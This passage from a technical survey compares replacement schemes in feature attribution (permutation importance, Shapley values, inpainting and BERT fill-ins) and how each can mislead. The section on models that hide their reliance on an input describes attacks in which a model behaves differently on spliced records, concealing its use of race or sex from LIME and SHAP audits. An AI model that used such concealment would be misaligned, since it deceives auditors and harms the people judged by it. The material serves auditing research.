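An auditor who leaves a model unchanged must run it on whatever inputs the replacement produces. Marginal, fixed and noise replacement all ignore the kept inputs, so they can produce combinations that the data would almost never contain. In the example of the two door sensors that always agree, two in ten marginal replacements gave the record (1,0). This did no harm because the model was the formula AND, which defines the output at (1,0) as 0. A trained network also has an output at (1,0), but no training example constrained it. Critics say that attributions that depend on such outputs reflect accidents of training.

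### Shuffling correlated inputs

In *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that implausible inputs distort permutation importance, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who introduced ROAR.) The method shuffles one column of a table, so that each record gets its value from another record at random, and measures how much the model's error grows. This is a removal test with marginal replacement, averaged over a dataset. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model takes both gender and pregnancy status as inputs, the test runs it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

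They simulated data for which the right answer was known:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network to 2,000 simulated records, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance. Each input was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. The first five inputs should tie, and they did in all three models when x1 and x2 were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression still gave the right order. In further simulations, the error was worse with small datasets. Adding records removed it when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

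A simpler simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no effect on it. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, so the 200 training records lie close to a diagonal line. Each tree cuts the plane into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each box. There are no records in the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, so any box that covers this corner must also cover an area that has records. In some trees, the box includes records where both inputs are high, and in others, records where both are low. The forest's prediction in the corner therefore mixes high and low outcomes. Shuffling x2 moves many records into such corners, which changes their predictions and makes x2 appear to matter.

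Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on the same data and found that their outputs varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. An input's importance therefore depends partly on which network is used.

These simulations show that flexible models can depart from the true relationship where they have no data, but not that shuffling misdescribes the models. The forest does split on x2, and its output changes when x2 changes. Hooker and Mentch judge importance scores against the equation that generated the data, whereas defenders of marginal replacement want to describe the trained model. Permutation importance will mislead a scientist who uses it to learn about the world. It does give an auditor of the forest a correct answer, though that answer may concern a part of the function that no real case reaches.

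### Wrong explanations of accurate models

Frye and colleagues looked for cases in which marginal replacement gives a wrong explanation of a model that makes no errors. They generated 10,000 records of 20 measurements each. In a normal record, all 20 are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest Shapley values to the first five measurements. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

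The errors come from combining kept measurements with values from other records. When the kept measurements are readings of 1, about half of the replacement records contain readings of 0, and the combined record is an outlier even if everything kept was normal. The detector is right to flag such records, although Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled behaviour outside the data. Marginal replacement can therefore mislead even when a model extrapolates well, if the replacement itself creates the property being explained.

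In another example, Frye and colleagues averaged Shapley values over a dataset to measure how much each input adds to a model's accuracy. They suggest thinking of the inputs as disease severity and treatment intensity, and of the outcome as death. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree learned these relationships exactly, yet marginal replacement gave treatment a negative contribution to accuracy. This value is correctly calculated, because when only the treatment is kept and severity is drawn at random, the tree lowers its estimate of the risk of death for intensively treated patients, who in fact die more often. It does not show that the treatment column makes the model less accurate. The same problem arose with a neural network that classified abalone as younger or older than the median age.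 Marginal replacement gave one body measurement a large negative contribution, while all the conditional values were positive.

Frye and colleagues trained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but on spliced digits it made sensible predictions only when most of the pixels were kept. A pixel's marginal credit therefore came mainly from nearly complete digits.

### Models that hide their reliance on an input

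A developer can also exploit implausible inputs deliberately. The two matching coins show how much room there is. Suppose a model outputs 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), the only records that ever occur, and let a be its output at (1,0) and b its output at (0,1). For the input (1,1), marginal replacement gives v(∅) = ½, v({1}) = ½ + a/2 and v({2}) = ½ + b/2, so the Shapley values are

φ_1 = ¼ (1 + a − b) and φ_2 = ¼ (1 − a + b).

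The developer can set the first coin's credit anywhere from 0 to ½ by choosing a and b between 0 and 1, without changing any output on real data. Conditional replacement gives each coin ¼ whatever the values of a and b.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues described an attack that hides a model's use of a sensitive input, such as race or sex, from LIME and SHAP. Broadly, the model applies one rule to records that look real and another to records that look spliced, and only the first rule uses the sensitive input. Accuracy tests use real records, so they test only the first rule. LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on spliced records, so their explanations mostly describe the second.

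The attack works only if spliced records are recognisable. If the sensitive input is unrelated to the others, replacing it alone leaves a realistic record and reveals the model's reliance on that input. But in a model with 13 inputs, this comparison has only one-thirteenth of the weight in the sensitive input's Shapley value, and all the other comparisons replace more of the record.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, after adding a bias related to sex. They then trained it further so that sex had the opposite effect for implausible records. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 99% of the people in the test set, and where the two disagreed, their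 probabilities differed by only 0.07 on average. Yet the Shapley value of sex, averaged over 100 people, became negative under both fixed and marginal replacement.

Frye and colleagues ran a similar experiment on census data, but it supports a different conclusion. They penalised a network whenever switching the sex on a person's record changed its output. Its accuracy stayed the same, and so did its predictions for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for the original and penalised networks. Zero is correct as a measure of how much the penalised network uses the sex column, because the penalty trained it to stop responding to sex, presumably by relying on related columns such as marital status. Frye and colleagues instead see a bias that marginal replacement fails to detect. An auditor can find the remaining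 disparity by comparing outcomes for men and women directly, as Datta and colleagues did. In contrast, Yeh and colleagues' network still responded to sex on realistic records, so marginal replacement misrepresented how it treats real people.

### How far a change in the model can move its credits

Lin and colleagues proved limits on these effects. If two models f and f′ take d inputs, their Shapley values satisfy

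‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × D,

where the left side is the ordinary distance between the two lists of credits and D is the largest difference between the models' outputs. For fixed and marginal replacement, D has to cover every conceivable input. For conditional replacement, it covers only inputs that the data can contain. Suppose two classifiers with 13 inputs never differ by more than 0.01 on possible data. Their conditional credits can then be at most 0.07 apart. Elsewhere their outputs may differ by as much as 1, so the bound for marginal replacement is 7.2, too large to be of any use.

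Lin and colleagues checked this with two logistic regressions, with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), on data in which the first two inputs were always equal. The models agree on every real record, and their conditional Shapley values were almost identical, but their marginal and fixed-baseline values could differ widely. When the first two inputs were less correlated, the models were more likely to disagree on real records, and conditional replacement lost some of its stability advantage over the other two methods. Even when their outputs agree, though, the two models use different inputs. Conditional replacement can't distinguish models that agree on the data, and it resists manipulation for the same reason.

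The guarantee for conditional replacement also requires the models to agree on rare records as well as typical ones. Suppose one combination of inputs makes up one in 1,000 cases, and a developer changes the model's output there by 1. The average output changes by only 0.001. But if the kept inputs identify that combination, conditional replacement draws only from those cases, and v(S) changes by 1. Yeh and colleagues prove that neither fixed nor conditional replacement is safe from such changes.

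In Yeh and colleagues' census experiment, the conditional value of sex fell by more than half. That drop probably overstates the weakness of conditional replacement itself, because of the two ways they estimated conditional values. One used a surrogate network, and they manipulated the surrogate rather than the model, which assumes that the attacker can tamper with the explanation software. The other used an estimate of how plausible each record was. They clipped this estimate, so even the least plausible records kept some weight.

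Conditional replacement is also more sensitive to small changes in the input, so two people with nearly the same record can get less similar explanations. L is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Under fixed or marginal replacement, L also limits how fast v(S) can change. Under conditional replacement, the limit is L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed inputs shifts as the kept ones change. For the first logistic regression, Lin and colleagues' formulas give L = 1.5. If the first two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional limit is 4.6. These limits are worst cases, but conditional credits also moved more than the others in the simulations.

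### When odd inputs do occur

Defenders of marginal replacement can reply that a model's behaviour on odd inputs is part of the function, and that it matters whenever such inputs can occur. If one of the two door sensors breaks and reads 0 while the door is open, the AND model will output 0. Conditional replacement never tries the record (1,0), so it can't reveal this error. A clerk may also record a man as pregnant by mistake, or a fraudster may send a bank whatever combination of answers gets a loan approved. Someone testing a model against such events needs to examine how it extrapolates.

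This is a good reason to test odd inputs, but not necessarily the ones that marginal replacement produces. A broken sensor changes one input, while a marginal Shapley value also averages over records in which most of the inputs come from another record. If the sensor fails by getting stuck at zero, a fixed baseline of zero represents the fault better than a random draw from past readings. The reply works best for removing one or two columns of a table and much less well for images, since no ordinary fault replaces half the pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from another.

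### Weighting records by their plausibility

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that runs the model on implausible records but gives those outputs little weight. They multiply the fixed-baseline value function by the probability density of the combined record:

v(S) = f(x_S, b) × p(x_S, b).

For the door sensors with a zero baseline, v({1}) is f(1,0) × 0, which is zero whatever the model outputs at (1,0). The value for the full record is 1 × 0.8, and each sensor gets 0.4. In the census experiment, the value this method gave to sex fell only slightly after the manipulation.

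The disadvantage is that the credits add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b), which mixes the model's output with how common the record is. An input can then get credit for making a record more plausible, even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. With the matching coins, the model f = x1 and a zero baseline, only the full record (1,1) has a non-zero value, ½, so each coin gets ¼, even though the output doesn't depend on the second coin. The ordinary fixed baseline gives the second coin zero credit.

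Yeh and colleagues also compared deletion scores, where lower is better, on 50 ImageNet images. For the model's output alone, the ordinary fixed baseline scored 0.504, the weighted version 0.549 and a conditional surrogate 0.556. For the output multiplied by density, the weighted version scored 0.207, the fixed baseline 0.270 and the surrogate 0.348. The fixed baseline and the weighted version each scored best on the quantity they were designed to explain. A clearer advantage of weighting is its shorter training time. It needs only a classifier that distinguishes real records from artificial ones, which took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate.

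### Restricting the draws

Another option is to draw replacements marginally and discard the implausible ones. For the door sensors, this removes every (1,0) and leaves exactly the conditional distribution. When the dependence is weaker, the result lies between the marginal and conditional distributions. In the Gaussian example, the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. If we keep x2 = 1 and accept only draws of x1 within two standard deviations of its conditional mean, the accepted draws average 0.70, compared with 0 for unrestricted draws and 0.9 for conditional ones. At (1,1), x2 then gets a credit of 0.35, most of the 0.45 it gets under conditional replacement. Marginal replacement is supposed to prevent credit for unread inputs, and discarding implausible draws brings much of that credit back.

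Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, restrict permutation importance by shuffling only the part of an input that the others can't predict. They convert the inputs to a normal scale, as the Gaussian copula method does, then predict one input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the records and add them back to the predictions. A second version generates knockoffs on the same normal scale, which are artificial copies that preserve the relations among the inputs. If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the inputs, the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones, but this isn't guaranteed for other data.

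Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation. Unrestricted shuffling again inflated the importance of x1 and x2 in a random forest, but not in their neural network, so the size of the error seems to depend on how the model was fitted. Both restricted methods gave estimates close to the theoretical values for the linear regression and the network, but their estimates varied more for the forest.

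However, restricted shuffling also changes the theoretical values. With the true equation in place of a fitted model, unrestricted shuffling gives x1 an importance of 0.167 at any correlation between x1 and x2. Restricted shuffling gives the same figure when the two are independent, but only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. The true equation makes no extrapolation errors, so the drop occurs entirely because restricted shuffling measures only what x1 adds beyond x2. For the matching coins, restricted shuffling would give both inputs zero importance, even though the model depends entirely on one of them.

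Errors from extrapolation can still be much larger than this. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to data on Boston house values, and it explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. Unrestricted shuffling gave the zoning variable the highest importance, about 220. Shuffling only the prediction errors reduced this to 0.72, although the knockoff version still gave 54. For a house with a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property-tax rate. The calculation used spliced records for which the model predicted values as low as minus $1 million. The attribution may accurately describe how the regression responds to such records, but it doesn't help explain why the house is cheap.

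The other models in the study were less affected. In a neural network, unrestricted shuffling roughly quadrupled the importance of access to highways, but the most important inputs stayed the same. A random forest changed little, although forests had been the most affected in the simulation. The type of model therefore does not reliably indicate whether extrapolation is a problem. Borgonovo and colleagues instead plot the model's predictions on records with replaced inputs next to its predictions on real ones. In the regression, a long tail of extreme predictions reveals the problem. This check is useful for accidental errors, but a model built to hide its reliance on an input could give ordinary-looking predictions on the altered records.

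One of their measures avoids distant records but is not limited to what an input adds beyond the others. It divides an input's range into narrow intervals, then calculates the slope of the model's output as each record's input moves from one end of its interval to the other, with the rest of the record fixed. The average squared slope, scaled by the input's variance, gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5 even at a correlation of 0.9, in line with their equal coefficients. For smooth models, small steps near real data may thus show which inputs the model uses, with little extrapolation. But as Hooker and Mentch note of local methods in general, slopes at the observed records will not reveal a jump in the model's output at a threshold far from any of them.

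## When a conditional replacement restores the evidence that was removed

Conditional replacement avoids implausible inputs by drawing values that fit the rest of the input. The better they fit, the more likely they are to restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is meant to recognise ships but has learned to detect water. To test it, someone keeps only the ship and has a generative model fill in the rest of the picture. The generator was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, in which ships are always on water, so it fills in water. The classifier detects the water and outputs "ship", which makes the ship look sufficient for that output even though it had no influence on it.

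Restored evidence is removed information that a conditional replacement rebuilds from the kept inputs. Even a generator that reproduced the data perfectly would restore whatever the kept inputs predict.

### How restored evidence limits the drop

Let x_R be the original values of the removed inputs, R the values drawn to replace them, and a = P(R ≠ x_R | x_S) the probability that the two differ. When they are the same, the output is f(x), so

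v(S) = (1 − a) f(x) + a E[ f(x_S, R) | x_S, R ≠ x_R ].

Subtracting this from f(x) gives the drop in a removal test:

f(x) − v(S) = a × ( f(x) − E[ f(x_S, R) | x_S, R ≠ x_R ] ).

The bracket is the average drop in the cases where the replacement changed something. If outputs run from 0 to 1 and f(x) = 1, the bracket can't exceed 1, so the overall drop is at most a. For other values of f(x), the same reasoning limits the change in either direction. The limit applies even to a model that uses only the removed inputs, for which removal ought to matter most.

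Two patches of sea never match pixel for pixel, so if any pixel difference makes a replacement count as different, *a* equals 1 for photographs and the bound is useless. The bound is useful if a replacement counts as different only when it changes the network's output.

Suppose that 98% of ship images and 30% of all images contain water, and that the classifier outputs 1 if there is water and 0 if there isn't. For a photograph of a ship at sea, split into the ship and its surroundings, the tests give these results:

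| Test | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Output when only the ship is kept | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Drop when the water is removed | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Output when only the water is kept | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when the ship is removed | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same operation, so one restored background causes two errors. The keep-only test makes the ship look sufficient (false sufficiency), and the removal test makes the water look irrelevant (false irrelevance), although the prediction depends entirely on the water.

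Together, the conditional results suggest that the classifier has two independent ways to recognise a ship, either of which is enough. A classifier that really had both would produce nearly the same numbers. Shapley values computed with conditional replacement don't separate the two cases either. They give 0.36 to the water and 0.34 to the ship, even though the classifier doesn't read the ship. Marginal replacement gives 0.70 to the water and 0 to the ship.

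The same test works well on an unusual image, such as a boat on a trailer, for which the classifier outputs 0. If the tester keeps only the boat, the generator paints water around it 98% of the time and the average output rises to 0.98, which shows that the classifier depends on the water. On typical images, conditional replacement hides this dependence, so a tester who has only typical images will never see it.

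### Source tags and padding

Real classifiers have learned such shortcuts. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a winning method in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition often identified boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design, with a deep neural network on the 2007 PASCAL VOC photographs. Both were accurate on horses, but relevance maps showed that for some images the older classifier relied mainly on a source tag in the bottom left corner that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari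 changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Wäldchen and colleagues use the tag as a second example of restored evidence. If a generator has learned that horses and tags go together, it will add a tag when given a horse, and a classifier that relies only on the tag will still be right. This example is weaker than the ship, however, because the horse predicts the tag poorly. In the published data, only about one horse picture in five has a tag. A generator that matched this frequency and was given only the horse would restore the tag about 20% of the time. The drop for the tag-only classifier would then be about 0.8, which is easy to detect. The danger is greater if the mask leaves part of the tag visible, because the generator can then complete it.

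The tag predicts the horse much more strongly than the horse predicts the tag, because the tags are distinctive of horse images. If a tester keeps only the tag, a generator trained on these photographs will tend to fill in a horse. Even the deep network, which relies on the horse, would then output "horse". The tag would appear to be sufficient for it, and the restored evidence could make a sound classifier look as if it uses a shortcut.

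Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. A generator asked to replace a blue border next to a blue sky would almost certainly paint more blue, restoring the evidence. The value of a would then be close to zero, and the test would show no dependence on the border.

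### Correlations in the world and in the dataset

Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the problem to a generator that over-represents correlations absent from the real world. This explains the source tag but not the water. Most ships are on water, so a generator would still paint it in no matter how many photographs it was trained on.

The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) separates the two cases. It divides a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part carries in the training data, but not where the predictor will be used. The source tag fits this definition because horses outside the dataset don't come with copyright notices. Water fits it only if the classifier will be used where ships and water don't go together, such as in a boatyard. *Navigating Shortcuts,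 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise notes that which features are spurious depends on the task and its intended solution.

Better data would help with the source tags, where the problem is a bad estimate of the conditional distribution. In a broader collection of photographs, almost no horses would appear with a source tag, so a generator trained on that collection would expose the shortcut. Better data would not help with the ships, because that problem comes from the conditional distribution itself. The share of ships on water would stay near 98%, and the drop still could not exceed about 0.02.

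### When the result is correct

If v(S) is meant to forecast the output from the kept inputs, 0.98 is correct. In this example, it is also the share of ship images that the classifier gets right, which is useful to anyone who plans to use the classifier on similar photographs.

Sarpong and Commey also reserve conditional replacement for measuring predictive importance and recommend marginal replacement for debugging. The error is taking 0.98 as evidence that the classifier responds to ships, and then relying on the classifier to recognize a boat in a car park.

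### Words that a language model can guess

The clearest measurements come from text, because a language model gives an explicit probability for each replacement word. In 2020, Siwon Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization, a removal test with conditional replacement. It hides one word at a time and replaces it with candidates from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. It then averages the classifier's output over these candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the average with the original output.

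Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) re-examined the method in *Double Trouble*. In one of their examples, a classifier judges whether two sentences contradict each other. The first is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and the second is about people preparing cars for racing. When "hot" is hidden, BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997. The probabilities for "air" and "balloons" are 0.988 and 0.963. By the bound above, removing "hot" can change the classifier's output probability by at most 0.0003, however the classifier uses the word.

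When BERT can guess a hidden word correctly, the word's attribution depends mainly on BERT. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random ones three times, and the scores of these words stayed near zero each time. Such words are common. BERT correctly guessed about 49% of hidden words in film reviews, 60% in sentence pairs and 65% in reading-comprehension passages, and gave these correct guesses an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86.

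Pham and colleagues also used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to compare BERT-based input marginalization with simply deleting the word. After they removed the highest-ranked 10% of words from film reviews and retrained the model, accuracy was 74.6% with the deletion ranking and 76.2% with the input marginalization ranking. Input marginalization did slightly worse, since removing the more important words should lower accuracy more. At 20% and 30%, the differences were not statistically significant.

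Realistic replacements helped little here because deleting one word reduced the classifier's accuracy by only one to five percentage points. LIME removes about half the words at once, which reduced accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those larger gaps with BERT gave small but consistent improvements in the retraining tests. When only one word is missing, the input stays fairly plausible and BERT has plenty of context from which to restore the word. Deleting many words produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, but it also leaves BERT less context for restoring them.

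### Filling photographs with an inpainter

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a gap in an image to match its surroundings. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added one to three attribution methods, including LIME. Their inpainter was trained on the same dataset as the classifier being explained, the situation Wäldchen and colleagues warn about.

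Agarwal and Nguyen first tested how well different fillers erase an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, cut out each bird and filled the hole in four ways. The table gives the share of images that an Inception-v3 classifier still labelled correctly:

| Filler for the bird | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
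| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting erased the bird better than blurring or greying, which leave its outline visible. The low figure also suggests that the inpainter seldom restored enough to identify the species. This is good evidence that conditional replacement can remove an object from its background. It is much less informative about the ship, because a ship strongly predicts water, while the birds' backgrounds only weakly predict the species. Some of the 8.9% may come from restored evidence, but some may come from habitat that stayed in the picture throughout. Noise left the same habitat in place and scored lower, but that comparison can't separate the two explanations because noise also disturbs the classifier.

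The keep-only direction gave worse results. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird in 50 photographs and used the inpainter to fill in the background, it produced unrealistic scenes with stray feathers and beaks. They attribute this to the inpainter not being trained for the task, and recommend using it only to remove objects. In a keep-only test, the stray feathers also restore evidence, because they give the classifier more signs of a bird than the kept pixels contained.

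In another example, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced this to 0.39, and an inpainted patch reduced it less. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the smaller drop to the more realistic picture. But the inpainter had completed the freight car, so the drop may have been smaller because the missing part had come back. We can't tell from the size of the drop which explanation is right.

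### A significance test with an inpainter

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, use conditional replacement in a formal test. They count part of an input as important if the model's output is surprisingly high compared with its outputs after replacement. The full version of the test draws K replacements and calculates

p = (1 + number of draws whose output is at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

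It then corrects for the number of parts tested, to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level.

This guarantee does not protect against restored evidence. Of 100 conditional draws for the ship's background, about 98 would contain water, so the p-value would be about 99/101, or 0.98, and the test would not select the water. This doesn't count as a false discovery, or even as a clear miss, because the definition of importance depends on the replacement distribution. Marginal replacement wouldn't help much, because about 30 draws would still contain water, giving a p-value of about 0.31. The test measures how unusual the output is, and water is too common to make the output unusual, even though removing it lowers the average output by 0.70.

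In Burns and colleagues' simulations, the full test was less sensitive when inputs were correlated than when they were independent. The share of important inputs it found fell from 98% to 72% for a neural network, and from 39% to zero for a model that responds only when two inputs both pass a threshold. The drop to zero probably occurred because the other inputs often made a high value probable, so the replacement passed the threshold too.

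They also applied a faster version, with one inpainted replacement per patch, to 50 ImageNet photographs. If a patch doesn't matter, replacing it should raise the output about as often as it lowers it, so the number of large rises indicates how many large drops are due to chance. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches as important. Replacing an airship reduced the probability of "airship" from 0.97 to 0.05. But the test also selected an ordinary patch of sky, whose replacement reduced the probability to 0.81 because the inpainter had filled it badly. Better generators reduce this kind of error, but they don't reduce the opposite one, in which accurate inpainting makes an important patch look irrelevant.

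### Painting in a rival class

Prompting the generator to paint something else can keep the old evidence from returning. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) do this to grade attribution maps in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They prompt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class. It then repaints the 10% to 50% of the image that the attribution map ranks highest. If the map correctly identifies the pixels responsible for the original answer, the classifier should switch to the second-ranked class.

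A switch counts for more if it can be traced to the repainted area. Cohen and colleagues make a new map for the rival class and measure how much of it lies in that area or in places that already supported the rival before the repainting.

In effect, this method draws from p(r | x_S, rival class) instead of p(r | x_S). The removed object is much less likely to return, but the replacement now supplies evidence for the rival class. The classifier may switch because it has lost the old evidence or because the new evidence outweighs it. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% of the image because, beyond that, the generator often produces the rival class by adding another object.

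The prompt may not prevent restoration if the two classes share a background. Suppose the classifier that relies on water ranks another type of boat second. A correct attribution map marks the water, but the generator will probably paint the other boat on water too. The classifier's evidence for "ship" would then still be there, so its answer may not change, in which case the correct map scores zero.

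The method also requires a generator that can produce recognisable images of the rival class. Cohen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 20 pictures of each ImageNet class and kept the classes for which the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for two convolutional networks and 704 for a vision transformer.

### Checks and remedies

The simplest check is to look at the filled images. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) did this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They used the image generator Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from photographs, then measured how much the removal changed the descriptions that 19 vision-language models gave. Two people checked each edited image to see whether the object was gone. The researchers reviewed every image that either person flagged and discarded the failures, leaving 1,306 edited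 versions of 307 scenes.

Discarding failed removals changes the reference distribution to only the draws that differ from the original. The drop is then the bracket in the equation above, without the factor a. For the ship, the bracket is 1 and a is 0.02. Reporting both numbers would show that the classifier depends entirely on the water and that the generator nearly always restores it. Discarding failed removals works only if realistic alternatives exist, such as a ship in dry dock, which is rare but real. Pham and colleagues considered leaving the original word out of BERT's suggestions, but for highly predictable words the other suggestions have almost no probability, so the resulting text would be unnatural. For example, almost nothing else fits between "prepare" and "air balloons".

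Another check is to compare the conditional and marginal results. If they agree, the relation between the kept and removed parts makes little difference to the test. For the ship they differ widely, at 0.02 for the conditional result and 0.70 for the marginal one. That gap is worth investigating, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a sound classifier confused by a ship pasted onto a street could produce the same two numbers.

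*Noise or Signal* (2020) reduces this ambiguity for photographs. It pastes the same objects onto backgrounds from their own class and onto backgrounds from a random class. Both sets contain cut-and-paste artefacts, so these can't easily explain a difference between them. Across ten classifiers, accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds. One classifier scored 91% with matching backgrounds and 78% with random ones. A test that used only matching backgrounds would have missed this dependence on the background. Some of the loss may still be due to the unusual combinations of object and scene that random backgrounds create.

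Testers can also plant a shortcut so that they know what a good test should find. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses two datasets built for this purpose. In Waterbirds, the type of bird is correlated with a land or water background. UrbanCars has two planted shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. Because the datasets' makers assembled the images from separate parts, Wang and Lu can keep the bird or car fixed and remove only the shortcut, or draw a new one independently, without using a generator that could restore the original shortcut.

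Such datasets could also test a generator, as long as it is trained on the same biased images as the classifier. A generator trained without the planted correlation would not learn to restore it, so it would pass the test but might still fail on a bias that it shares with the classifier.

Removing correlated parts together prevents a conditional replacement from using one to restore the other. Pham and colleagues suggest replacing whole phrases instead of single words, and Wen and colleagues merge neighbouring objects of the same kind, such as candles arranged in a heart. If a tester removes both the ship and the water, and what remains contains no evidence of either, the output falls to 0.30. This shows that the pair matters but not which member the classifier uses. It is also not always clear how much to remove. Without "hot air balloons", the sentence still ends in "for takeoff", so BERT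 will probably suggest something else that flies.

A generator trained on other data can help with biases specific to one dataset, such as the source tag. But the PASCAL VOC photographs came from Flickr, and a generator trained on photographs from the web may have learned the same tags. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second inpainter of a different design and found the same differences between people and models. Their conclusions are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one generator. The second inpainter doesn't rule out biases that generators share, though, because any two generators trained on ordinary photographs will put ships on water.

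A tester can also limit what information the generator uses. *PixelMan* (2024) addresses a common failure in image editing, in which a deleted object partly reappears because the generator copies information from similar objects nearby, such as other apples in the picture. It blocks the connections through which the generator would draw on those objects. A tester could do the same with the ship, but the filling would then no longer depend on all the kept inputs. Each blocked connection makes the replacement less conditional and more marginal, and brings back the risk of implausible images. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes that even a perfect inpainter would hide the shape of the mask but add extra information about the class through what it paints.

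Some precautions against bad fillings also exclude cases where the filling would restore the removed evidence. Wen and colleagues don't remove sea, sky, walls or ground, and they discard any mask that covers more than 30% of the image, because removing such large areas can make a generator invent a different scene. These rules are sensible for that purpose, but researchers who follow them can't discover that a model uses the sea to recognise ships.

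A model can also fill in the removed evidence itself, even when the generator hasn't restored it. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenes, removing a fishing rod made people see a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The models often inferred the missing context from the surroundings, and some described the removed object as if it were still there. When this happens, a small change in the output correctly reflects how the model behaves. A tester has to check the edited image as well as the output to tell whether the generator restored the evidence or the model inferred it.

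## When the choice of kept inputs gives the answer away

The values that fill a gap can restore removed evidence, but the position of the gap can also reveal the answer. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither helps to tell them apart. Suppose a selector, a program that chooses which part of each photograph to keep, keeps the sea if there is a boat and the sky if there is an island. A classifier trained on these fragments can learn to label sea "boat" and sky "island", and it will always be right. In a keep-only test, the sea then seems sufficient for "boat", although half of all photographs with sea show islands.

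Two probabilities separate what the sea reveals from what the selector reveals:

P(boat | the photograph contains sea) = 1/2,

P(boat | the selector kept the sea) = 1.

Selection leaks information when the choice of which inputs to keep reveals something about the answer, apart from the values of those inputs. This requires that the choice depend on the answer and that the classifier be able to use it. What replaces the removed inputs also matters, because a grey patch shows exactly what is missing, while a realistic one may not.

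### What the masks reveal

Rong and colleagues separate the information in the mask, the record of which pixels a test keeps, from the information in the pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image. The information that M and x′ jointly carry about C is the same whichever of them one looks at first, which gives

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is what a retrained classifier can learn from the filled images, so it largely determines the result of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third, the "mitigator", is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known.

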